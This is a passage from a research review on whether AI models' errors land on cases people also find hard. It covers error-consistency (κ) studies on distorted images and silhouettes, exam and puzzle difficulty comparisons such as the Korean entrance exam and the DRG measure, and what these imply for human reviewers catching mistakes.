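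Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the published results for 52 image-recognition networks on model-vs-human. People still agreed with each other more than with any network, which was the benchmark's main finding. The ranking of the networks was less certain. Each network's interval overlapped its neighbour's, although the overall order was fairly stable, with about 94% of pairs keeping their order when the data were redrawn. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, one network had the highest κ with people, but any of the top ten could have been second. The Brain-Score intervals are approximate because the leaderboard doesn't store networks' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.

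Given these results, a published κ may be good evidence that people and networks make different errors, but poor evidence that one network errs more like people than the next network in a ranking.

Klein and colleagues suggest that future studies use at least 1,000 trials per decision maker and aim for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. This advice is hard to follow when studying a strong model's remaining errors, because a model that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Researchers can lower its accuracy by using harder or distorted cases, but its errors on those cases may not show where it fails on routine work.

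### Comparing error rates instead

Sometimes researchers know how many people missed each question but not which people, as with the Korean university entrance examination. Park and colleagues therefore plotted each model's error rate on each question against the examinees' error rate and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means the model's error rate rises one percentage point for each point the examinees' rate rises, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't rise.

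Test-time reasoning made the lines for strong models much flatter. The slope fell from 0.74 to 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.81 to 0.32 for Claude Opus 4.5. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro was right 98% of the time and had a slope of 0.01. These flatter lines could look like evidence that strong models' errors have little to do with human difficulty.

However, the slope has to flatten as errors disappear. Let *x* be the human error rate on a question and *y* the model's. The slope of the fitted line is Cov(*x*, *y*) / Var(*x*). If the model's average error rate is *e*, the covariance is largest when all its errors are on the very hardest questions, so

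slope ≤ *e* × (*x*_max − *x*_mean) / Var(*x*).

The human error rates don't change when a new model takes the test, so this limit shrinks in proportion to *e* and is zero for a model that makes no errors.

Suppose people get 20% of the questions wrong on the easier half of a test and 80% wrong on the harder half. A model with an overall error rate of 10%, and all its errors on the harder half, gets 20% of the harder questions wrong and none of the easier ones. The slope of its error rate against the human error rate is 0.20 / 0.60, or about 0.33. A better model with an overall error rate of 2%, and all its errors also on the harder half, has a slope of about 0.07. Its slope is lower only because it makes fewer errors.

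A researcher can avoid this by dividing the slope by the overall error rate, which gives 3.3 for both models. Another way is to average the human error rates on the questions each model missed, which gives 80% for both. Park and colleagues' alternative, Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain, compares each model with the examinees separately on easy and hard questions.

The line is also flat for a model that gets almost everything wrong, because it fails easy and hard questions alike. This helps explain why reasoning had the opposite effect on the much weaker Qwen3-VL-2B, raising its slope from 0.44 to 0.88. The slope tends to be steepest for models of moderate ability, so comparing it across models of very different accuracy can mislead in either direction.

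Another way around the shortage of errors is to measure how strongly a system favours one answer over another, since even two systems that never make a mistake can differ in which images are borderline for them. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, did this for pairs of categories such as cars and chairs. They used a network's internal activity to calculate how strongly it favoured one category over the other for each image. They did the same with recordings from the visual areas of two monkeys' brains and then correlated the scores.

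The two monkeys had a correlation of about 0.57 with each other, while 43 networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. In this experiment, the networks that did better on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, resembled the monkeys less on this measure, which does not fall merely because errors become rare. But the method needs access to internal activity, which outside researchers usually don't have for commercial models, and it can't identify the mistakes a user would encounter.

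### What κ leaves out

Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to quicksort and mergesort, which sort a list in different steps but produce the same result. They describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use similar strategies. However, consistent errors are necessary only when the errors are systematic. Two people who use the same method and make mistakes only through lapses of attention will have a κ near zero, because their lapses come at different times. Wolff and colleagues expect such lapses to cause a larger share of people's mistakes when people have longer to look at a picture. A low κ on easy cases may therefore partly reflect random lapses by people.

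κ also takes no account of which wrong answer each party gave. If a person calls the silhouette of a bear a dog and a model calls it a keyboard, that counts as agreement, because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also use misclassification agreement, which measures how often two decision makers give the same wrong label when both are wrong. On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to people on this measure, although people's κ with each other remained higher than their κ with models. The measure needs plenty of shared errors, so it tells us little about clear pictures.

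κ also does not reflect how much an error matters. Misreading a 5-milligram prescription as 50 milligrams and misspelling the patient's street each count as one error.

κ does not depend on whether anyone would have suspected the error. The advice to walk to the car wash, which a user rejects at once, affects κ the same way as a miscounted mug hidden in a spreadsheet.

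## Experiments on image recognition

Image recognition suits this comparison because people and networks can label the same pictures from the same short list of names. Most of the evidence comes from distorted pictures, because both make too few mistakes on ordinary ones to compare.

### Shape and texture

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet, using the same pictures for both. The people had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chosen one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks choose among 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers grouped these into the same 16, counting every dog breed as "dog", for example.

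Ten people had identified the objects in each of three kinds of altered picture: black silhouettes, line drawings, and images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. For the combined images, shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It is about 0.96 for people and much lower for standard networks, which rely more on texture. Such a network should fail wherever the texture is misleading, even if the outline is obvious to a person.

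On these pictures, κ was 0.331 between one person and another, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Agreement with people was similarly low for CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain (0.066), and for AlexNet, which dates from 2012 (0.080). CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other. On all three kinds of altered picture, networks agreed with one another more than people did.

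Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether networks that did better on ImageNet made more human-like errors. They found no trend on the shape-and-texture pictures or the line drawings. The consistency between human and network errors (κ) rose with ImageNet accuracy on silhouettes, where accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation in κ, but fell on ordinary photographs. The photographs are the closest of the four image sets to everyday use, but only two people had classified them, and people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare.

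People got 75% of the silhouettes right and the networks averaged 54%, so the rise in κ on these images could have happened only because the networks' accuracy came closer to people's.

### More training data

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of pictures, which became the model-vs-human benchmark. Five sets contained sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style. The other twelve contained pictures with distortions such as noise, low contrast or rotation, at increasing strengths. The 52 networks they tested differed in architecture, training objective and number of training pictures, which ranged from one million to nearly a billion.

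The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. On twelve sets, κ between networks and people stayed far below the human ceiling and was no higher for the networks that handled distortion best. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and the shape-and-texture pictures), the more accurate a network was, the more its errors resembled people's. Networks with the most training data gained most. On sketches, a few of them had a higher κ with people than with other networks, which the researchers had not seen before. One was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text.

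κ rose on the five sets where people were still more accurate than the networks, but not on the twelve where the networks had overtaken them. The limit that accuracy places on κ would produce some of this pattern even if training data had no effect on which pictures were hard for a network, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that more data makes networks' errors more like people's.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, was more accurate than people overall but had a poor κ. CLIP had the best κ with a similar amount of data. To find out what made CLIP unusual, the researchers used it to relabel ImageNet and trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the new labels, but the network got no better at handling distorted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did very poorly on these pictures. CLIP's advantage seems to have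 come from its objective and architecture together.

Most other changes to the training objective had little effect. Self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels, made similar errors to standard ones. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny deliberate alterations to a picture, increased shape bias, and stronger training increased it more. But it also made the networks worse at handling ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. A network can evidently come to use shape more as people do while becoming less like them in what it can recognise.

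There is better evidence that the content of the training data affects errors. Geirhos and colleagues predicted that two identical networks trained on very different pictures would agree less about which pictures are hard than two different networks trained on the same pictures. Their results supported this, and they suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts.

### Scale, generative models and blur

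In 2023 researchers tested two much larger models on the same benchmark. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Imagen is a generative model, trained to produce pictures from text, but it can also classify them. Imagen reached a κ of 0.31 with people, the highest until then, and a shape bias of 0.99. The researchers suggested that learning to generate pictures might be the reason. This mattered to vision scientists because some of them think that human sight also works partly by generating expectations of what is there.

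Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation in February 2026. Imagen shrinks each picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before classifying it, which removes fine detail. They therefore blurred the pictures given to a non-generative model, an open version of CLIP called OpenCLIP ViT-H-14. With no retraining, the model's κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and its shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96. Shrinking the pictures to Imagen's resolution gave a κ of 0.35.

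Because κ depends on accuracy, it helps to turn these results into a more direct number, which is how often people were right on the pictures that a model missed. If people's average accuracy is *p* and the model's is *m*, this is

*p* − κ(1 − *c*_exp) / (2(1 − *m*)).

If a model's errors were unrelated to human difficulty, people would correctly identify 72% of the pictures it missed, the same as for the other pictures. The lower people's accuracy on the pictures the model missed, the more its errors fall on pictures that people also miss. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to the published averages.

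| | Accuracy | Shape bias | κ with people | People's accuracy on the pictures it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 72% | 0.96 | 0.43 | 41% |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.87 | 0.26 | 48% |
| OpenCLIP | 78% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 48% |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.99 | 0.31 | 50% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 75% | 0.91 | 0.35 | 45% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 72% | 0.96 | 0.37 | 45% |

These figures are rough, because they treat averages over many kinds and strengths of distortion as if they came from one set of pictures. Still, they are almost the same for the three unblurred models. Imagen's higher κ seems to come from its accuracy being close to people's, rather than from making errors on harder pictures. ViT-22B's size makes no visible difference in the last column. Blurring improves the result by a few points, and a typical person does only a few points better than that.

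People who see a picture for only 200 milliseconds take in coarse patterns better than fine ones, so a blurred picture is closer to what reaches their visual cortex. This would explain why blurring raised κ, although too much blur lowered it again. Wolff and colleagues also had a computer search for the filter that would raise κ most. It found another filter that removes fine detail, which gave a κ of 0.38, but they tuned it on the same pictures they used to test it.

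Blurring the images lowered the model's accuracy to exactly the human average. It removed some information that people also miss in a brief glimpse. A reviewer can look at a picture for as long as she likes, so matching the errors people make after a glimpse does not make a model's mistakes easier or harder for her to catch.

### Models that are more accurate than people

By 2025, models trained on pictures from across the web had seen many noisy and blurred ones, so doing well on these older distortions no longer showed that a model could handle unfamiliar images. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs, another covers it with stickers cut from other pictures, and a third divides it into a chequerboard and makes the squares alternately much brighter and much darker.

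Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average they got 47.0% right, and the best person got 55.2%, compared with 67.5% for the best model. On the chequerboards the top model got 98.6% and the best person 63.4%, but on the mosaics the best person was slightly ahead. At the strongest setting the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and some models could still identify it, probably from the visible background.

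In the plotted results, the κ between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, though the main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues note that older models had a similar range, and conclude that models have become more accurate but not more human-like. They describe the best models as using superhuman strategies.

This conclusion goes further than their κ values can support. Each person saw a different set of pictures, so there is only one human answer per picture and no way to calculate how well two people agree on these distortions. A κ of 0.45 could be far below that level or close to it. κ also falls when a model recognises an object under stickers and a person can't, but only the model's failures matter to someone who has to check its work.

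For the silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) used a human ceiling of 0.489. The two highest κ values belonged to recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 at 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.59, although the paper's title suggests that errors become less like ours as models improve.

The paper's title describes most of the accurate models but not the few best aligned with people. Across all 45 models, though, accuracy and κ had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so the more accurate models tended to err slightly more like people. This relationship is loose, since in a random pair of models, the more accurate one has the lower κ 37% of the time.

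The formula from the benchmark table gives a clearer picture here, since all the figures come from the same 80 silhouettes.

| | Accuracy | κ with people | People's accuracy on the silhouettes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 71.9% | 0.489 | 37% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 | 48% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 37% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 | 32% |
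| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.7% | 0.482 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 | 39% |

SigLIP has a lower κ than CLIP mainly because it is more accurate. It missed only 13 silhouettes to CLIP's 20, and the ones it missed were, if anything, harder for people. The lower κ is therefore weak evidence for Athreya and Malladi's claim that SigLIP shares little of the human error pattern while CLIP nearly reaches the human ceiling.

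All the commercial models in the table failed on silhouettes that people also found hard. Only 22% of people's answers were right on the 18 silhouettes that Claude Opus 4.6 missed. Even on the silhouettes that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 missed, people's accuracy was close to the 37% they scored on those a typical person missed, and well below their accuracy on those the two older networks missed. Strong models' errors on this test are therefore mostly on silhouettes that humans find hard, and a low κ is a poor reason to think otherwise.

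κ fell from 0.589 for Opus 4.6 to 0.329 for Opus 4.7. The newer model got only three more silhouettes right, too small a change to explain the drop, but the ones it missed were easier for people than those the older model missed. A new version of a model can evidently fail on different cases from the old one, so a reviewer familiar with one version may not be able to predict where the next will go wrong. But each model made only 15 to 18 errors, so a handful of silhouettes accounts for most of the drop, and it would be unwise to infer a trend from it.

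A model can have a high κ on silhouettes and still not match people on other visual tasks. In another of Athreya and Malladi's tasks, models picked the odd one out of three objects. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people's most common choice 40% of the time, compared with 39% for always picking the same position.

### Mistaking one thing for another

κ ignores which wrong answer a system gives. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared which category people and networks mistook for which. They used about 83,000 human answers to pictures with twelve kinds of distortion, again with 16 categories.

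Confusions often run more in one direction than the other. For example, someone might call a bear a dog more often than they call a dog a bear. Caglar and colleagues measured this imbalance for all 120 pairs of 16 categories. For people, 71% of the pairs were lopsided, but the two directions differed by only about 4 percentage points on average. For networks, 54% were lopsided, with an average difference of 14 points. So people spread their mistakes over many pairs, while networks tend to concentrate theirs in a few categories.

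The first measure is weaker evidence because it counts a pair as lopsided if the two directions differ at all, so it depends on the number of errors and on chance. The difference in strength is stronger evidence because it held for each person separately, and the older networks in the comparison were about as accurate as people.

The category that received most of the networks' wrong answers changed with the distortion, whereas for people it stayed much the same. This would make a network's errors hard to spot one at a time but easier to spot in bulk. If a camera's pictures become grainy and the network starts labelling too many objects as clocks, its user may notice the number of clocks before she notices any one mistake. In fog, the network might report too many bottles instead.

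The result also held for the networks that the model-vs-human benchmark ranks as most human-like on κ, including CLIP. Training networks on distorted pictures made their confusions weaker, sometimes weaker than people's, but the confusions still covered fewer pairs than people's did. It is apparently easier to get a network to fail on the same pictures as people than to get it to give the same wrong answers.

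A network's wrong answers depend partly on which things it treats as alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to change these groupings directly in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). They noticed that networks group closely related things well, such as breeds of dog, but often miss broader relationships. One standard network placed lizards near some plants and fruits, probably because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

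Their method starts with people's answers to the question of which of three pictures is the odd one out:

1. They adjust one network, the teacher, until it imitates those answers, including how unsure people were.
2. The teacher then judges a very large number of new triplets made from ImageNet pictures, far more than people could.
3. They train other networks to match the teacher's judgments, while keeping each one close to what it had already learned.

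The results were tested against new judgments from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more often than one person agreed with the rest (62%). On the same triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer also rose, from less than 0.2 to about 0.5.

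The training also raised every network's accuracy, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. This is the most direct evidence from image recognition that changing the training objective can remove errors on images that people find easy. But the main results concern similarity and accuracy rather than κ, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors were closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgment has flaws that a system should not copy.

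There is less evidence that model size increased the overlap between human and model errors than that data or the training objective did, since the 22-billion-parameter model had no advantage over OpenCLIP. Models trained on more data made more human-like errors on some kinds of picture, though partly because they were more accurate. Changing the objective from labels to self-supervision made little difference, and blurring accounts for the apparent benefit of learning to generate pictures. Training on human similarity judgments looks more promising because it directly targets the difference between models and people. The makers of the commercial models don't disclose enough about how they built them for anyone to separate the effects of size, data and objective.

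### From distorted pictures to ordinary photographs

Most people who use image recognition don't give it silhouettes or cats with elephant skin, but errors on ordinary photographs are hard to collect. One model that Li and colleagues tested got 99.8% of undistorted ImageNet photographs right when choosing among 16 categories. At that rate, collecting 20 errors would take about 10,000 photographs.

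Distorted pictures are a reasonable guide to some real tasks, such as reading a smudged scan or a night-time security recording. People and models both lack information in those cases, so their errors are likely to overlap. A model's rare mistake on a clear photograph must have another cause, and the κ for noisy pictures does not show that people would find that photograph hard.

Viewing time further weakens the inference. In most of these experiments, a picture counts as hard if people misidentify it after seeing it for a fifth of a second. Many of those pictures would be easy with a longer look. A reviewer may therefore find it easy to correct a model's error on a "hard" picture, if she knows which picture to check.

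For ordinary photographs, the best evidence comes from harder naming tasks. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested 13 versions of a small network on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, using the full list of 1,000 categories. The versions differed in architecture, the order of the training data and other settings. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the photographs, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the photographs had been equally hard and the networks' errors independent, 13 networks with 69% accuracy would all have been right on less than 1% of the photographs and all wrong on practically none.

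Meding and colleagues then compared 11 very different networks, including CLIP. They called a photograph "trivial" if at least 10 of the networks classified it correctly, and "impossible" if at least 10 classified it incorrectly. By these definitions, 46.0% of the photographs were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. Labeling errors explained only a small part of this pattern. When they removed both groups, many pairs of networks agreed no more often than expected by chance. Much of the agreement between networks in the earlier experiments may therefore come from the images rather than from similarities between the networks.

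Next they showed people pairs of photographs, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a network. People chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The least accurate participant scored 72%, and none needed experience of machine learning. In a follow-up, eight people described what was in the photographs. The impossible ones tended to show several kinds of object, have no clear main subject or show things in an unusual way. Networks were right on 61% of the photographs that looked normal and 34% of those that looked very odd.

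This is encouraging for reviewers, since it means that many errors on ordinary photographs come with a visible warning, though people would not necessarily have made the same errors. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a lamp and a coffee mug, and is officially labeled "mug". A person can recognize all three objects but can't tell which one the label names. She can also guess that a network will have trouble with the photograph. Errors of this kind may be human-easy, but they are not alien, because the reviewer has a reason to suspect them.

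However, the experiment tested people only on the two extremes, leaving out the 42.5% of photographs on which the networks disagreed, where the warning signs are presumably weaker. The networks also made many more mistakes than a current model would. If later models have learned to handle cluttered desks and odd angles, their remaining errors could be on photographs without warning signs. They could equally be on the most cluttered photographs, and the published comparisons on ordinary photographs are too old or too small to show which.

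Users now also ask models to do more with a photograph than name what is in it, such as count the mugs or say which one is on the left. People find both tasks easy, but a model that can name the objects may still fail at either.

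## Exams and puzzles with known human difficulty

Exam boards and puzzle sites often record how many people get each question wrong. Researchers can give the same questions to a model and see which ones it gets wrong, without distorting anything first.

### Errors on easy questions up to GPT-4

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions and rearranging information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

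Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. For anagrams, the score depended on the number of letters, and the researchers used people's judgments to set the scale. "efe" ("fee") scored 18, and "ngiotuq" ("quoting") scored 50. Expected failure can differ from actual failure, but it may be the better guide to which answers a user would think to check.

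Almost all the models made more errors as difficulty rose, but they also failed on some of the easiest questions. Neither making models larger nor training them to follow instructions solved this. The one exception was a range of easy science questions on which GPT-4 was almost perfect. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. None of Meta's LLaMA models answered 60% of questions correctly, even at the easiest level.

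Even the lowest level of a task could be hard for people, so some of these errors were not on easy questions. The question about the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto had a difficulty of 92, yet it was the easiest of the three published examples for that task. GPT models' failures on very short anagrams are more convincing evidence of errors on questions people find easy.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to check the models' answers, and counted how often they accepted a wrong one. They found no range of easy questions in which either the models made no errors or people could spot them. People also frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. Checking had become harder in one respect, because early models often dodged a question or replied with something irrelevant, while later ones much more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer. In *Large artificial intelligence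 language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, Schellaert concluded that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much.

In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave examples from four newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They picked these pairs for the contrast, so the examples show that such errors still happened in late 2024 but not how often.

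Later models make fewer errors on puzzles that people find easy. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) includes 57 Dutch word puzzles that all three people who tried them got right. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 79% of these. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, solved 95% but still missed a few.

### Reasoning on the Korean exam

The Korean university entrance examination allows a closer look at strong models. Park and colleagues collected 664 of its mathematics questions from 2014 to 2025, including 339 with known error rates. An educational broadcaster gathers students' answers right after each exam and publishes the error rates on its website, but only for questions worth three or four points. The 339 questions therefore exclude two-point questions, which are generally easier. Of the 339, 148 are "Easy" (up to half of examinees missed them), 113 are "Medium" and 78 are "Hard" (more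 than three quarters missed them).

The models answered the questions with little or no reasoning and then with test-time reasoning, which raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 9% to 93% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 13% to 88%. Models could have seen these public questions in training, but GPT-5 did no worse on the one exam that took place after its training data ended.

Park and colleagues plotted models' error rates against the examinees' and described three regimes.

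| Regime | Models | Slope | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Small open models without reasoning | 0.25 to 0.63 | High at every difficulty |
| Human-aligned | Small open models with reasoning; GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 without it | 0.63 to 0.88 | Rises with the examinees' error rate |
| Below-cohort | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning | 0.01 to 0.32 | Below the examinees' |

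Reasoning moved small models from the first regime to the second, and it moved strong models from the second to the third. The boundaries between regimes are loose, since the no-reasoning and human-aligned regimes each include a model with a slope of 0.63.

The below-cohort slopes are flat partly because few errors remain. Dividing each slope by the model's overall error rate gives about 2.1 for GPT-5.1 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. The examinees' slope is 1 by definition, and they missed roughly half the questions, so their ratio is about 2. By this estimate, the two models' remaining errors are concentrated on hard questions at least as much as the examinees' errors are. The estimate is rough, and at least one of the published lines is faulty. Gemini 3 Pro's line has a slope of 0.01 and an intercept of −3.8, which would put its error rate below zero on every question.

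Averaged over all the models, reasoning cut the error rate from 54% to 17% on easy questions and from 75% to 41% on hard ones. With reasoning, the models were 2.4 times as likely to get a hard question wrong as an easy one. But fewer than a quarter of the questions were hard, and they accounted for only 35% of the errors with reasoning and 27% without it.

Models also wrote more on questions that people found harder, with about 102 more tokens (word fragments) for each extra percentage point in the examinees' error rate. At that rate, models would write about 8,000 more tokens on a question that 90% of students missed than on one that 10% missed.

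### Easy questions lost through overthinking

More reasoning sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Among the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees missed, Park and colleagues found 11 that Qwen3-VL-32B usually got right with less reasoning and usually got wrong with more. They found 7 such questions for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4 for GPT-OSS-120B.

On one question that 38% of students missed, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, after 576 tokens. With more reasoning, it wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and got the question wrong in all five attempts, answering either 16 or 4√13. On a textbook question about geometric series, it wrote about 32,000 tokens before giving a wrong answer.

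For the two Qwen models, the researchers compared separately trained versions, so the extra reasoning was not the only difference. When they kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings, they found two to four such questions for each of four models. Overthinking therefore does occur, but on only 1% or 2% of the questions.

The five published examples were not human-easy cases, since between 32% and 58% of examinees missed each of them.

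### What Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain measures

Park and colleagues wanted a measure that would distinguish models with the same score but different errors. For each tier, they count the questions on which a model's error rate is higher than the examinees' (*a*) and lower than the examinees' (*b*). The sub-cohort fraction is

SCF = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

so it is the share of questions on which the model does worse than people. Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG) compares how much reasoning lowers this share on hard and on easy questions:

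DRG = (SCF_hard without reasoning − SCF_hard with reasoning) − (SCF_easy without reasoning − SCF_easy with reasoning).

A positive value means reasoning helped more on hard questions, relative to people, and a negative value means it helped more on easy ones.

DRG measures where the improvement occurs, not where the remaining errors are. Suppose that, with reasoning, two models are both worse than people on 10% of hard questions and 50% of easy ones. Without reasoning, both were worse on 90% of the easy questions, but one was worse on 60% of the hard questions and the other on 40%. Their DRG values are +10 and −10 percentage points, even though both models still do worse than people mostly on easy questions, and by the same shares.

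Park and colleagues do not always distinguish where a model improves from where it still fails. Their opening illustration gives a DRG of +18 to a model that fails where people fail and −4 to a model that fails on easy questions. The formula does not guarantee that pattern, because a model that improves mostly on hard questions could well still fail on easy ones.

Across 22 model families, most DRG values were between −7 and +30. DRG had a correlation of only 0.34 with accuracy, and with so few families the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 had similarly high scores, but their DRGs were +18.0 and −4.0, so reasoning evidently helped them on different questions.

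A simpler measure would subtract the gain in accuracy on easy questions from the gain on hard ones. If each model answered each question once, this would be identical to DRG, because a single wrong answer is always worse than the examinees' average and a single right answer is always better. With five attempts, the two measures can differ. Under DRG, a model that fails once in five on a question that 10% of people miss counts as worse than people, and one that fails four times in five on a question that 90% miss counts as better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a high DRG of +24.3, but its accuracy rose about equally on hard and easy questions (a difference of −0.5 points), so the choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to improve mainly on hard questions.

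Neither measure helps with the strongest model in the study. The main results give Gemini 3 Pro a score of 99.4%, which means about two errors in 339 questions. If errors fell at random, both would land in the Easy tier about one time in five, so even two easy errors would be weak evidence of a pattern. (The researchers left this model out of the 22 families because its results without reasoning were unreliable.)

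### Mistakes that people and models share

Other studies compare models with people on questions that need no mathematics. Abductive reasoning means looking for the best explanation of some facts. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used 160 short stories with the middle missing. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. People and models had to choose whether, in between, Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The expected answer is that his phone rang.

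Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 questions, and on average they got 78.8% right. The eight models tended to do better on the questions that more people got right (the correlation was 0.668, after controlling for question length). People were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. These averages imply that R1 missed about 17 questions.

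This is strong evidence that the models' errors fell on cases that were also hard for people, but flaws in the questions may partly explain it. People scored 47.8% on the questions R1 missed, no better than guessing between two options. Some of those stories may not contain enough information, or a reasonable reader may prefer the explanation that the answer key marks wrong. A filtering step had also selected pairs of explanations that an older language model could not easily tell apart.

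People also took longer on the stories for which models wrote more reasoning. After allowing for length, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

The everyday scenarios in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, such as the soup that Ali left on the table, give similar results for moderately capable models. In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object in the question. When the coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% answered correctly when the object was stew. The models' answers also changed with the object, and for gemma-4-12b the correlation with people's accuracy on these questions was 0.40.

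The stew question is hard for humans, but a researcher who labelled difficulty by intuition would probably call it easy because it looks trivial. If a model's answer is that the stew gets warmer, a quick reviewer is likely to make the same mistake and approve it.

The main experiment's correlation of 0.89 is based on averages for 22 groups of questions. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual questions, so this correlation is not directly comparable with Arthur's 0.668.

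### Questions that only people or only models find hard

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that larger models do not align better with how difficult students find questions. They used questions from the American medical licensing examination, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test.

The finding about scale concerns how well models predict question difficulty. The researchers showed 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult students would find it. The rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.44 for GPT-4.1, 0.34 for the newer GPT-5 and 0.28 on average. These correlations don't show where the models themselves err, because a model could predict difficulty poorly and still make its own mistakes on the questions students find hardest.

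To study the models' own errors, Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class of students. They fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The researchers then compared each question's fitted difficulty for models with its difficulty for people.

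| Exam | Correlation between model and human difficulty | Hardest third for people: questions that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: questions that fewer than half of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

The correlations are weak, but the last column shows that the models as a group rarely failed on easy questions. The mismatch comes mainly from hard questions that almost all of them solved. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved three quarters of all the questions, which leaves little variation to correlate with human difficulty. The results are evidence that different questions are hard for models than for humans, but not that models fail on easy ones.

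The last column includes only questions that more than half of the models missed, so it leaves out errors that only one model made. GPT-5 missed 2% of the SAT reading and writing questions and 8% of the mathematics questions, but these figures don't show which questions it missed. The much smaller Qwen3-8B also missed 8% of the mathematics questions, which could mean that some questions or answer keys are faulty.

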